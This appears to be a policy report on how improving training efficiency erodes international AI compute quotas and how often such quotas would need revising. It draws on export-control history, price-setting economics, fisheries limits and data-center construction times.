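Only the gains from algorithms and data would loosen a quota in total FLOP, because the other two factors make operations cheaper without reducing their number. Together, these two gains come to 40x in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. A quota in chip-hours would also be loosened by software gains, which bring the rate to 1.9x a year.

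#### The scale of training

Some methods save more compute the larger the training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, with different amounts of compute. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 x 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP, they estimate that all the improvements they studied give a total gain of more than 20,000x, or about 2.2x a year. Most of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

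This result extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and it leaves out post-training. If it holds, though, much of the measured progress came from using an old invention on a larger scale. A party with a fixed quota could not scale up, so its quota would become outdated more slowly than the historical estimates imply. Gundlach and colleagues also find that progress comes in jumps, with long periods of small refinements in between. An average yearly rate could therefore be too high for several years and then far too low.

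#### Compute that moves to post-training

Most of the estimates count only pre-training, because companies publish little about their post-training compute. Suppose one model takes 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, and a later, equally capable one takes 5 x 10^23 of pre-training and 5 x 10^23 of post-training. The total is the same, but researchers who count only pre-training will report a twofold saving. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in the data, though Grok 4 used a lot. As post-training grows, these estimates will increasingly overstate how fast a quota that counts all training becomes outdated.

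Post-training has also brought savings that studies of pre-training alone miss. Ho cites an earlier estimate that early reasoning models reached scores on science and mathematics tests that would otherwise have taken roughly ten times the training compute.

### Running a model for longer

Reasoning models improve their answers by working through a problem at length before responding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as one way to raise capability after training, in contrast to older approaches that relied mostly on more training compute and data. A quota that counts only training compute would not limit this extra reasoning.

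Villalobos and Atkinson, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute to train it. If the reverse also holds, a party at its training limit could use ten times as much compute per answer to match a model trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, that would equal one to two years of progress.

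Running models is also getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found in another 2025 paper, which Scher quotes, that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5x to 10x a year. About 3x a year remained after they allowed for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Other studies report declines of 9x to 900x, but these usually compare the price per token, and newer models often use many more tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, costs more to run than the larger model it outperformed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the 3x to distillation, since small models improve whenever the large models they imitate do.

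People disagree about how much the cost of running a model limits what anyone can do with it. Scher thinks it matters little for dangerous uses and cites a study in which models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that the cost is high enough to matter for the hardest tasks models can now do. If Scher is right, a party could easily afford to make up for a training limit by running its models longer. Barnett expects that regulators might then also have to monitor how people run models, though dangerous amounts of reasoning may need large clusters that inspectors already watch.

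A quota on all AI compute would close part of this gap, because every answer would use up some of the allowance. A party could still save its allowance for a few very hard problems. If the parties count only training, they should at least include the compute a model uses to write training data for another model. Otherwise a party could move much of the training work outside the quota.

### A range that negotiators could defend

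For a quota that counts all training compute in FLOP, negotiators could defend assuming that training efficiency improves 3x to 10x a year, with 6x as a working figure. The lower end is the historical rate, which leaves out most gains from post-training. The upper end matches Anson Ho's best guess and the median of the direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Estimates near 2x rely on one person's guesses about nanochat or on extrapolating a very long way from small experiments. If the aim is to keep others from reproducing a model that already exists, 16x to 20x a year is a better planning figure.

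None of the evidence rules out an improvement of 2x or 50x a year, and the rate chosen within that range greatly affects how well a quota works. If the parties cut a quota each year assuming efficiency improves 3x, but the true rate is 10x, after two years the quota will allow about eleven times as much effective compute as they intended.

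## How often would a quota need revising at a given rate of progress?

Proposals to limit compute usually call for regular revision but don't specify how often. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to convene an expert panel "regularly", and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls for regular updates to thresholds and accounting standards. Ansari cites the researcher Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

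How often a quota needs revising depends mainly on the yearly drift factor g and on how much drift the parties will accept. The formulas and tables below are this report's own calculations, except where the text names a source.

### From drift to an interval

After t years, one unit of quota allows g^t times as much effective compute as it did on the day the parties set it. Suppose the parties can accept growth by a factor of k but no more. (This k has nothing to do with the k in the capability formula above.) They have to revise the quota by the time T at which g^T = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

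T = ln k / ln g

At g = 6, for example, a quota doubles in worth after 0.693 / 1.792 = 0.39 years, or 4.6 months.

| Yearly drift g | Example | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Better hardware alone, for a power quota | 32 months | 105 months | 3.7x |
| 3 | Older estimate of training efficiency | 7.6 months | 25 months | 243x |
| 6 | Working figure for training efficiency | 4.6 months | 15 months | 7,776x |
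| 16 | Catching up with existing models | 3.0 months | 10 months | About 1 million x |
| 60 | Highest estimate for catching up | 2.0 months | 6.7 months | About 780 million x |

The last two rows are not forecasts, because such rates may not last five years. But even at 3x a year, by the end of its term a five-year quota would allow 243 times what the parties agreed to. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves three years between review conferences, which would allow growth of 27x at g = 3 and 216x at g = 6 if nobody changed the numbers in between.

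Parties that accept a tenfold increase in what a quota allows, instead of a doubling, get only 3.3 times as long between revisions.

A fixed compute limit also becomes looser each year as training methods improve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines the parties raising a compute limit in gradual steps as AI becomes safer to develop. At g = 6, leaving the number unchanged already relaxes the limit as much as raising it sixfold each year would if training methods stood still. Parties that wanted to relax the limit only twofold each year would have to cut the number to a third of its previous value each year.

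### Better chips shorten the interval a little

A quota that counts chips loosens as chips get faster and as training methods improve, and the two effects multiply. If next year's chip performs 1.6 times as many operations, and each operation contributes six times as much to training, one new chip can do as much training as 1.6 × 6 = 9.6 old ones. At that rate, the amount of training the quota allows doubles every 3.7 months, compared with every 4.6 months from better training methods alone.

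Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. Better hardware contributes 0.47 (ln 1.6) and better training methods contribute 1.79 (ln 6), so hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the drift. Switching from a chip count to total FLOP would remove that fifth and lengthen the interval by about a quarter, a modest gain for adopting the unit that inspectors find hardest to check. If g were 3 for training efficiency instead of 6, the switch would lengthen the interval by 43%, from 5.3 to 7.6 months.

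A party benefits from better chips only as it replaces its old ones, but Scher and Thiergart point out that developers can use a better training algorithm in their next training run.

### Reviews take time

The parties need time to gather evidence, agree on a number and give everyone notice. Call this delay L. If they begin a review T years after the last change took effect, the new quota binds at T + L, and by then drift has reached g^(T+L). To stay within the factor k, they have to begin after no more than:

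T = ln k / ln g - L

Finke gives some idea of how long L might be. For states that want to leave an agreement on AI, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. That is short by the standards of diplomacy. It falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements, so most agreements give longer. A revision is not a withdrawal, but states that want four months' warning before a rival leaves may well want as much before their own quotas shrink. With L at four months, the longest gaps between a change and the start of the next review are:

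| Yearly drift g | If drift must stay below 2x | If drift must stay below 10x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 months | 21 months |
| 6 | About 20 days | 11 months |
| 10 | Impossible | 8 months |
| 16 | Impossible | 6 months |
| 60 | Impossible | 2.7 months |

"Impossible" means that the effective compute a quota allows doubles before a review can finish, even if that review starts the day the last change takes effect.

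The parties can avoid much of this problem by setting the new quota for the date it takes effect, not the date the review began. They then need to forecast only four months of progress, and even a poor forecast helps. If they assume g = 6 and the true figure is 16, the new quota will be about 1.4 times as loose as they intended on its first day. With no allowance for the delay, it would have been 2.5 times as loose.

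The thirty-day changes that the draft treaty allows would avoid the delay in an emergency. At g = 6, drift over thirty days is about 16%, so the parties lose little if they need the whole month to agree.

### Reviews also cost something

The formulas so far leave out the burden of a review, so they imply that the parties should revise every day. In practice each review takes up negotiators' time, reopens the argument over shares, leaves some owners with chips they are no longer allowed to use, and attracts lobbying. Finke warns that companies and others could organize around an agreement's expiry date to influence whether states renew it, and a scheduled review would give them a similar target.

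To weigh these costs against drift, suppose each review costs a fixed amount K and a wrong quota does harm each year equal to c times the square of the log drift. Squaring makes large errors disproportionately harmful. With the logarithm, a quota twice as loose as intended does the same harm as one twice as strict.

The parties do best to set a quota that is too strict at first, exactly right halfway through the interval and too loose at the end. With an interval of T years, the log drift then runs from -(T/2) ln g to +(T/2) ln g. The average of its square is (ln g)^2 T^2 / 12, so the total cost per year is:

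K / T + c (ln g)^2 T^2 / 12

The first term falls as reviews become rarer and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, at:

T = (6K / (c (ln g)^2))^(1/3)

Nobody knows K or c. If, for example, one review is as much of a burden to the parties as a year under a quota twice as loose as they wanted, the best interval is about 16 months at g = 3, 12 months at g = 6, 9 months at g = 16 and 7 months at g = 60.

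Raising the rate of progress from 3x to 6x shortens the best interval between revisions by only about 28%, whereas a fixed limit on drift would shorten it by 39%. The reduction is smaller because the parties respond to faster progress partly by reviewing more often and partly by accepting a larger error. In the example, the quota swings between about half and twice its intended worth at g = 3, and between 0.42 and 2.4 times its intended worth at g = 6.

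Because of the cube root, wrong guesses about costs change the best interval fairly little. A review would have to cost eight times as much for the best interval to double. The best interval also depends on what the parties count as harm. If they insist that the quota never be looser than intended, they have to make it right at the end of the interval instead of the middle, and the best interval becomes 37% shorter at every rate of progress.

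### Firms that reset their prices

Economists have studied nearly the same problem in how firms set prices. When a shop keeps its price fixed while other prices rise, its real price falls, but changing the price costs money, if only for printing new menus. Sheshinski and Weiss (1977), in *Inflation and costs of price adjustment*, worked out that such a firm should hold its price for a fixed period until the real price falls to a lower limit, then raise it in one jump to an upper limit and start again. The real value of a fixed quota rises rather than falls, but the mathematics is the same, with ln g in place of inflation.

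Sheshinski, Tishler and Weiss (1981), in *Inflation, Costs of Adjustment, and the Amplitude of Real Price Changes*, find that faster inflation always makes firms' price changes larger but can make them more or less frequent. Alvarez, Beraja and colleagues (2019), in *From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices*, show that when the cost of changing a price is small, the frequency of changes rises with inflation to the power of two-thirds and their size rises with inflation to the power of one-third. The quota formula gives the same powers because it uses the same squared loss and fixed cost.

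The prediction has held up fairly well. Alvarez and colleagues tested it on the prices of 506 goods in Argentina between 1988 and 1997, when yearly inflation ranged from almost 5,000% to below zero. They estimated that, at high inflation, the frequency of price changes rose with inflation to a power between one-half and two-thirds. Firms kept a price for about a week during the hyperinflation of mid-1989 and for about half a year after 1993. Quotas would fall at the high end of this inflation range. A drift of 6x a year corresponds to inflation of 500%, and 60x is slightly above Argentina's average for 1989.

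Sheshinski, Tishler and Weiss followed Israeli makers of instant coffee and noodles from 1965 to 1978 and found the same two responses in sequence. When average inflation rose from 0.25% to 1.1% a month, the firms made larger price changes but not noticeably more of them. When it reached 2.9%, they also began to change prices more often. Contrary to one prediction, the firms did not let their real prices fall further before raising them. They needed a government agency's permission for each increase, which makes them a little more like quota holders, although the agency seems to have approved every request.

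A shopkeeper can change a price alone, but changing a quota requires the consent of rival governments. K is also unlikely to stay fixed. If a cut becomes harder to agree on in proportion to its size, waiting saves nothing, and many small cuts are better than a few large ones. Inspections also get more expensive as the quota shrinks, because inspectors have to find smaller clusters. The draft treaty's starting limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100-equivalents. If that limit shrank as fast as training efficiency grew, it would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years at g = 3 and a year and a half at g = 6.

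*Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) separates the cost of finding out whether a price is still right from the cost of changing it. Surveys show that firms check their prices more often than they change them. In the model, this is because a check that finds only a small error doesn't justify a costly change. An agreement could work the same way, with a technical body checking training efficiency every few months and governments voting only when the error is large. The paper also considers changes that come at random instead of as a steady trend. The best interval between checks then follows a square-root rule, under which the parties should check twice as often if the size of the surprises doubles.

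### Planning on the wrong rate

All of this assumes that the parties know g, and the evidence leaves a wide range. If they cut the quota every year by an assumed factor and never check it, then after t years its worth differs from what they intended by a factor of:

(true g / assumed g)^t

The table shows the result when the parties assume 6x.

| True g | After one year | After three years | After five years |
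|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Half as much as intended | An eighth | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1.7x as much | 4.6x | 13x |
| 16 | 2.7x | 19x | 135x |
| 60 | 10x | 1,000x | 100,000x |

Overestimating progress also causes problems. In the first row, after five years the parties would be using a thirty-second of the effective compute they had agreed was acceptable, and some would probably have left the agreement. A pre-announced schedule of cuts therefore needs regular correction. If the parties measure actual progress at each yearly review and reset the quota accordingly, the error factor returns to one each time, so the worst case in the table is 10x instead of 100,000x.

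Errors in the timing of reviews matter much less than errors in the size of the cuts. Suppose the parties choose their interval for g = 3 when g is actually 6, but cut by the right amount whenever they meet. They will meet too rarely, yet in the cost model their yearly cost is only 12% above the minimum. If g is actually 60, the cost is a little over twice the minimum. So it makes sense to settle on a rough interval early and focus on measuring how much compute a given capability now takes.

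A quota fixed for five years would fail at any plausible rate of progress. Even if training efficiency only doubled each year, the same quota would allow 32 times as much effective compute by the end. Faster progress calls for more frequent reviews, but less than proportionally. At 6x a year or more, a four-month delay uses up most or all of a twofold tolerance, so shortening the delay helps at least as much as adding reviews.

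### When harm comes all at once

The cost model assumes that harm builds up smoothly and that a later cut can stop it. This is reasonable if the worry is a gradual loss of control over the pace of AI. The assumption fails if a quota becomes dangerous as soon as it allows someone to train a particular kind of model.

Barnett argues that such a moment would be almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest public models fill about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government that deleted its copy could not prove that no others remained. A review that came a month too late would do little good, however well the quota had worked on average.

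In that case the parties should care about the greatest drift before a change binds, not the average. Let M be the safety margin, meaning the factor by which the quota would have to grow in worth before it allowed a dangerous model. The rule is then:

T + L < ln M / ln g

With a margin of 100, a delay of four months and g = 6, the parties would have to begin a review within 27 months. With a margin of 10, they would have 11 months. T + L grows only with the logarithm of the margin, so the parties must square the margin to double it. They should plan on a high value of g, because a quota that is too strict the following year would not make up for a dangerous model. At g = 60, a margin of 100 gives them about nine and a half months.

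M is even harder to estimate than g, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at 3x a year. They warn that the next such invention could come with little warning. Another jump that large would use up most of a tenfold margin at once, so the parties would need a way to act between reviews.

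## What happened when earlier limits were set in units whose power kept growing?

No government has run a compute quota long enough to see how its effect changes, but regulators have limited other things that kept getting more powerful. The closest case is the American limit on exports of high-performance computers, which officials raised seven times between 1994 and 2002 before replacing its unit of measurement in 2006. The United States has since limited exports of AI chips, and fisheries managers have long dealt with boats that catch more fish per day than they used to.

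### American limits on powerful computers

During the Cold War the United States and its allies tried to keep powerful computers away from Communist states, which could have used them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers, agreed to coordinate their exports. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) recount in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, that for seven years the two countries worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold, requiring special safeguards for any computer rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more.

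This limit had to rise as technology improved, whereas a quota has to shrink. It marked the point above which a computer was rare enough to be worth controlling, so officials raised it as ordinary machines caught up. Computer makers wanted faster increases. About a year after the 195 limit was published, a Silicon Graphics employee asked President Clinton to lift it because the company's workstations had already passed it. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up. If a review were going to shrink quotas, the companies holding them would press for delay instead.

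The same study estimated in mid-1995 that governments could no longer control machines below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and it expected that level to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. This implies that hardware performance was growing about 1.4x a year. A later forecast is consistent with that rate. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit for the Senate, officials expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001.

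The table compares this pace with the limits, most of which come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996, the limits shown are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers there had a lower limit until August 2000.

| Published or announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Months since last change | Growth in limit | Growth in ordinary computers at 1.4x a year |
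|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 1992 | 195 | | | |
| 24 February 1994 | 1,500 | 25 | 7.7x | 2.0x |
| 25 January 1996 | 7,000 | 23 | 4.7x | 1.9x |
| 27 July 1999 | 12,300 | 42 | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1 February 2000 | 20,000 | 6 | 1.6x | 1.2x |
| 30 August 2000 | 28,000 | 7 | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 10 January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 | 3.0x | 1.1x |
| 2 January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 | 2.2x | 1.4x |
| 3 February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 49 | New unit | 4.0x |

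Between 1992 and 2002, officials changed the limit every 17 months on average, less time than ordinary computers took to double in speed, though the gaps between changes varied widely. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least every twelve months, and their forecast implied that ordinary machines would overtake the 7,000 limit within a year or two, but officials left it in place for three and a half years.

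The limit also rose much more than hardware performance did, nearly a thousandfold in ten years against about 28-fold. Some of the difference reflects the end of the Cold War and pressure from exporters. Officials also changed the computers they used to justify the limit, from ones with eight processors in 2000 to servers with 32 in 2002.

At 1.4x a year, a limit loosens by about 1.6x in 17 months. At 6x a year, the working figure for training efficiency, a quota would loosen by that much in a little over three months. In about eight months, it would match the drift over the whole gap from 1996 to 1999.

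### The wait that Congress imposed

After unlicensed computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute, Congress passed a law in November 1997 requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia or China. Officials had ten days to object. The President could raise the notification level, but only six months after sending Congress a report justifying the increase.

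*Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, describes the first uses of the rule. Clinton proposed 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999. When the waiting period ended on 1 February 2000, he announced an increase to 12,500. The new level took effect on 14 August, and sixteen days later he announced 28,000, which could not apply until the following February. So the administration already considered each of the first two levels out of date by the time it took effect.

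Congress later shortened the wait from six months to 60 days, the period now in the U.S. Code, and the increase announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March. The six-month wait had been tolerable while computers improved at 1.4x a year, because they gained only about 18% in that time. At 6x a year, a quota would loosen 2.4-fold during a six-month wait and by about a third during a 60-day wait.

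Officials tried to allow for the delay by setting limits for machines that manufacturers expected to sell soon. In August 2000 they chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected the 26,000-MTOPS machines to go on sale within months. This approach depended on accurate forecasts. The report justifying the 2002 limit predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be on sale in large numbers early that year. According to IT World Canada, auditors later found that these servers had not become widely available.

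### What the reviewers found

Goodman and colleagues proposed setting the limit between two bounds. The lower bound was the level below which governments could no longer control computers, because manufacturers had sold too many of them through too many dealers. The upper bound came from the military uses that the government wanted to prevent. In mid-1995 the first important group of these started at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. The gap was shrinking, because at 1.4x a year the lower bound would pass 7,000 in about 16 months and 10,000 in a little over two years. A shrinking compute quota would have the same problem once it fell below what inspectors can detect.

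GAO, the auditing office of Congress, thought the evidence for the lower bound was thin. In *Export Controls* (1998), it objected that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and had not examined what countries of concern could do with them. GAO also found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated foreign sales and had to obey American controls, so Russia and China could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that asking whether foreign companies sold such machines was an outdated way of judging the problem. Officials could not explain to the auditors how they had arrived at the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers.

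Military needs did not rise with the limits. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a computer rated at 958 MTOPS, and Johnson told the Senate that the designers of the Joint Strike Fighter had used machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. By then military buyers in Russia and China could import such machines without a license. The 1997 law required the President to report on every military use that a new limit would make possible, but GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known uses. The administration set its limits by what was widely available and had no comparable analysis of what was dangerous. Negotiators could make the same mistake with a quota, because it is much easier to count the world's chips than to estimate how much compute a dangerous model would need.

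### Replacing the unit

By 2000 the unit itself, MTOPS, was also becoming a poor measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast a computer could fetch data from memory or move it between its parts. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives had found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

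Clusters were a bigger problem because the limit applied to each machine, so a buyer could import many small computers and connect them. By May 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the limit that Clinton set fifteen months later. A cluster took more work than a single large machine, but American laboratory officials said that people in China and India knew how to build them. A quota on a party's total compute would avoid this problem, because connecting chips doesn't change how many there are.

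As early as 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete and suggested indexing them. Goodman and colleagues warned in 1995 that the measure was getting worse at separating computers worth controlling from the rest. In December 2000, GAO found wide agreement inside the government that MTOPS was outdated and recommended a panel of experts, which the Commerce Department convened in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, adopted the new formula in December 2005, and the United States put it into its regulations in April 2006. Replacing the unit took more than five years after GAO's report, whereas changing the number had sometimes taken less than six months.

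The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more and gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The Commerce Department said in the Federal Register (2006) that the old formula was hard to calculate and did a poor job of ranking computers.

The change also made it harder to see how strict the limit was. There was no simple conversion between 190,000 MTOPS and 0.75 weighted teraflops, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials had not documented how they chose the new figure. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had attached extensive conditions to licenses for 29 computers. Under the new limit, 28 of those could be exported to countries such as China without a license. If the parties to a quota changed its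 unit, they would need to publish every party's holdings in both units. Otherwise, some of them could loosen the quota while presenting the change as a technical correction.

### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began limiting exports of AI chips to China. Its rule covered chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon sold China the H800, which had the processing speed of an H100 but exchanged data too slowly for the rule to cover it.

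A year later the department changed the unit. It dropped connection speed and controlled chips by total processing performance, keeping the figure of 4,800. It also added lower limits for chips with a high score for their size, to stop buyers from combining many small, fast ones instead. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, compared with about 15,800 for an H100. But the H20 had more memory than the H100 and could read it faster, which made it useful for running models. In April 2025 the department required licenses for the H20 as well, because of its memory and connection speeds.

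Officials were again correcting for what the unit left out, but the gaps came less from general progress than from a manufacturer designing chips to fit the rule. Holders of a quota in H100-equivalents would have the same reason to look for chips whose strengths the conversion table omits.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a system of national compute quotas. The Biden administration exempted 18 close allies, kept blocking chip exports to countries under arms embargoes, and capped exports to most of the rest. The standard cap was 790 million points of total processing performance per country for 2025 through 2027 in total, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count toward the cap. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its cap, and companies that met security standards could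 apply for larger allowances.

Because the caps counted processing performance, faster chips would have loosened them very little, but better training methods would still have loosened them. If training efficiency improves 3x to 10x a year, each counted point of performance could do 27 to 1,000 times as much training at the end of 2027 as at the start of 2025.

Nobody found out how well the caps would have held up as chips improved, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Its reasons included the burden on companies and the offense to dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. These objections were about who could get how much, so a different unit or review date would not have settled them.

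### Fishing days

Fisheries managers often limit the number of boats or the days they may fish. Crews then fit better nets, sonar and satellite navigation, so they kill more fish on each permitted day. Managers call this effort creep. Palomares and Pauly (2019), in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power*, collected 51 estimates of how fast fishing power grows and found that studies of longer periods give lower rates. Their fitted curve implies growth of about 4% a year for a study covering ten years and a little under 3% for one covering 25.

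One possible reason is that researchers tend to study a fishery just after an important new device is introduced. Estimates of AI training efficiency may have a similar bias, since several of the highest estimates cover only two or three years.

At 3% growth a year, the fishing power of a day at sea doubles in about 23 years. Even at that slow rate, fisheries managers who ignored the growth for a few decades ended up with fleets far more powerful than their limits implied. Training efficiency that improves 6x a year gains 3% in six days.

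The Vessel Day Scheme in the western Pacific shows one way to correct for growing fishing power. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of eight island states, control waters that supply much of the world's skipjack tuna. Since 2007 they have limited purse seiners, ships that surround schools of fish with a net, to a total of roughly 45,000 fishing days a year. Each member receives a share of the days, which it can sell to fishing companies or trade with other members. Each day of fishing counts as one and a half days for a ship longer than 80 meters and as half a day for one shorter than 50 meters.

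The length rule works like a table of H100-equivalents and has the same weakness. It corrects for the size of the ship but not for equipment such as floating buoys that use sonar to estimate how many fish are below them and report by satellite. The members have to allow for such improvements when they set the total each year. Cutting the total does them little harm because they sell their days, and a smaller total raises the price of each one. A state that used its compute quota for its own AI projects would get no such compensation for a cut.

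### Updating clauses in AI laws

Two current laws contain compute thresholds and say how to update them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If a FLOP becomes six times as useful for training each year, it becomes 1.6 to 2.4 times as useful during those three to six months.

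The Act doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the Commission wants to cover only the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as developers use more compute, as American officials did with MTOPS. If it wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. In its guidelines of July 2025, a month before the duties for developers began to apply, the Commission kept the threshold at 10^25.

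California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition, but only the legislature can change it. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

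## How do construction times for data centers and chip factories limit revision?

A party would have to buy chips and build data centers to use its quota, and large data centers take years to build. Training efficiency improves so fast that the parties would want to revise the quota about once a year, so it would change several times before the party finished a large one. The party could then own billions of dollars' worth of equipment that its quota no longer covered.

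### How long it takes to add compute

According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. Developers who need tens of thousands usually buy them, which takes about half a year. For some chips the wait is now longer. In *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*, Faisal (2026) reports, from Taiwanese supply-chain sources, that new orders take 26 to 40 weeks for Nvidia's B300 and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300.

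A typical American data center takes 12 to 18 months to build (Sims, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays or cancellation*, 2026). The largest sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years (GlobeSt, *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers*, 2026). Epoch AI expects lead times to grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in a developer's compute, so the parties with the largest quotas would need the longest notice of a change.

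Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that American power plants that opened in 2025 had requested a grid connection a median of five years earlier. Data centers don't go through the same process, but they need the power, and some have to wait years for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. Arshad (2026) reports in *A 'mismatch in timing'* that data centers' demand for power is growing 19% a year, while the grid is growing only 2%.

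Chip factories take even longer to build. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC plans to start production at new factories in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reports that Samsung has warned the memory shortage could last until 2028, and that one supplier needs up to 30 months to fill some circuit board orders.

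The table shows how much more effective compute a fixed quota would allow by the end of each wait.

| What a party is waiting for | Lead time | Drift at 3x a year | Drift at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 order | 14 to 26 weeks | 1.3x to 1.7x | 1.6x to 2.4x |
| B300 order | 26 to 40 weeks | 1.7x to 2.3x | 2.4x to 4.0x |
| Typical data center | 12 to 18 months | 3x to 5x | 6x to 15x |
| Very large data center | 2 to 3 years | 9x to 27x | 36x to 216x |
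| New chip factory at full output | 3 to 5 years | 27x to 243x | 216x to 7,776x |

If the parties cut the quota to offset drift of 6x a year, and one party started building a typical data center to fill its quota, the quota would shrink to between a sixth and a fifteenth of its original size by the time the data center opened.

### Two sites from start to full power

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI is building its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing, next to an existing building, to 28 February 2025. The company installed its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and the first cluster, with about 278,000 H100-equivalents, was running less than eight months after the clearing. By mid-June 2026 the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, its computers drew 946 megawatts, and it had cost an estimated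 $35.8 billion. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027, two years after work began.

The site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI has taken longer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that construction started in the second quarter of 2024 and that about half the site was running by April 2026. Epoch AI then expected it to reach its full 1.2 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two years after the start. Construction of five other sites in the same program began between mid-2025 and early 2026 and is projected to finish in late 2028.

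If quotas had governed these projects, with a review every six months, Abilene would have gone through four reviews during construction. Cutting quotas sixfold a year, the parties would have reduced Abilene's to a thirty-sixth of its original level by the time the site reached full power. Colossus 2 would have gone through two reviews between the first land clearing and June 2026, and its quota would have fallen to a sixth of its original level.

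Building in phases reduces the money lost to a quota cut. Colossus 2 had cost about $9.1 billion when its first cluster started. A party that learned of a cut at that point could have avoided spending much of the remaining $27 billion if it could still cancel its orders.

### How quickly old chips retire

A capacity quota can shrink without wasting chips only as fast as existing chips wear out or become obsolete. The median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, but a chip's working life is probably longer, since chips can run finished models after they are too slow to train new ones.

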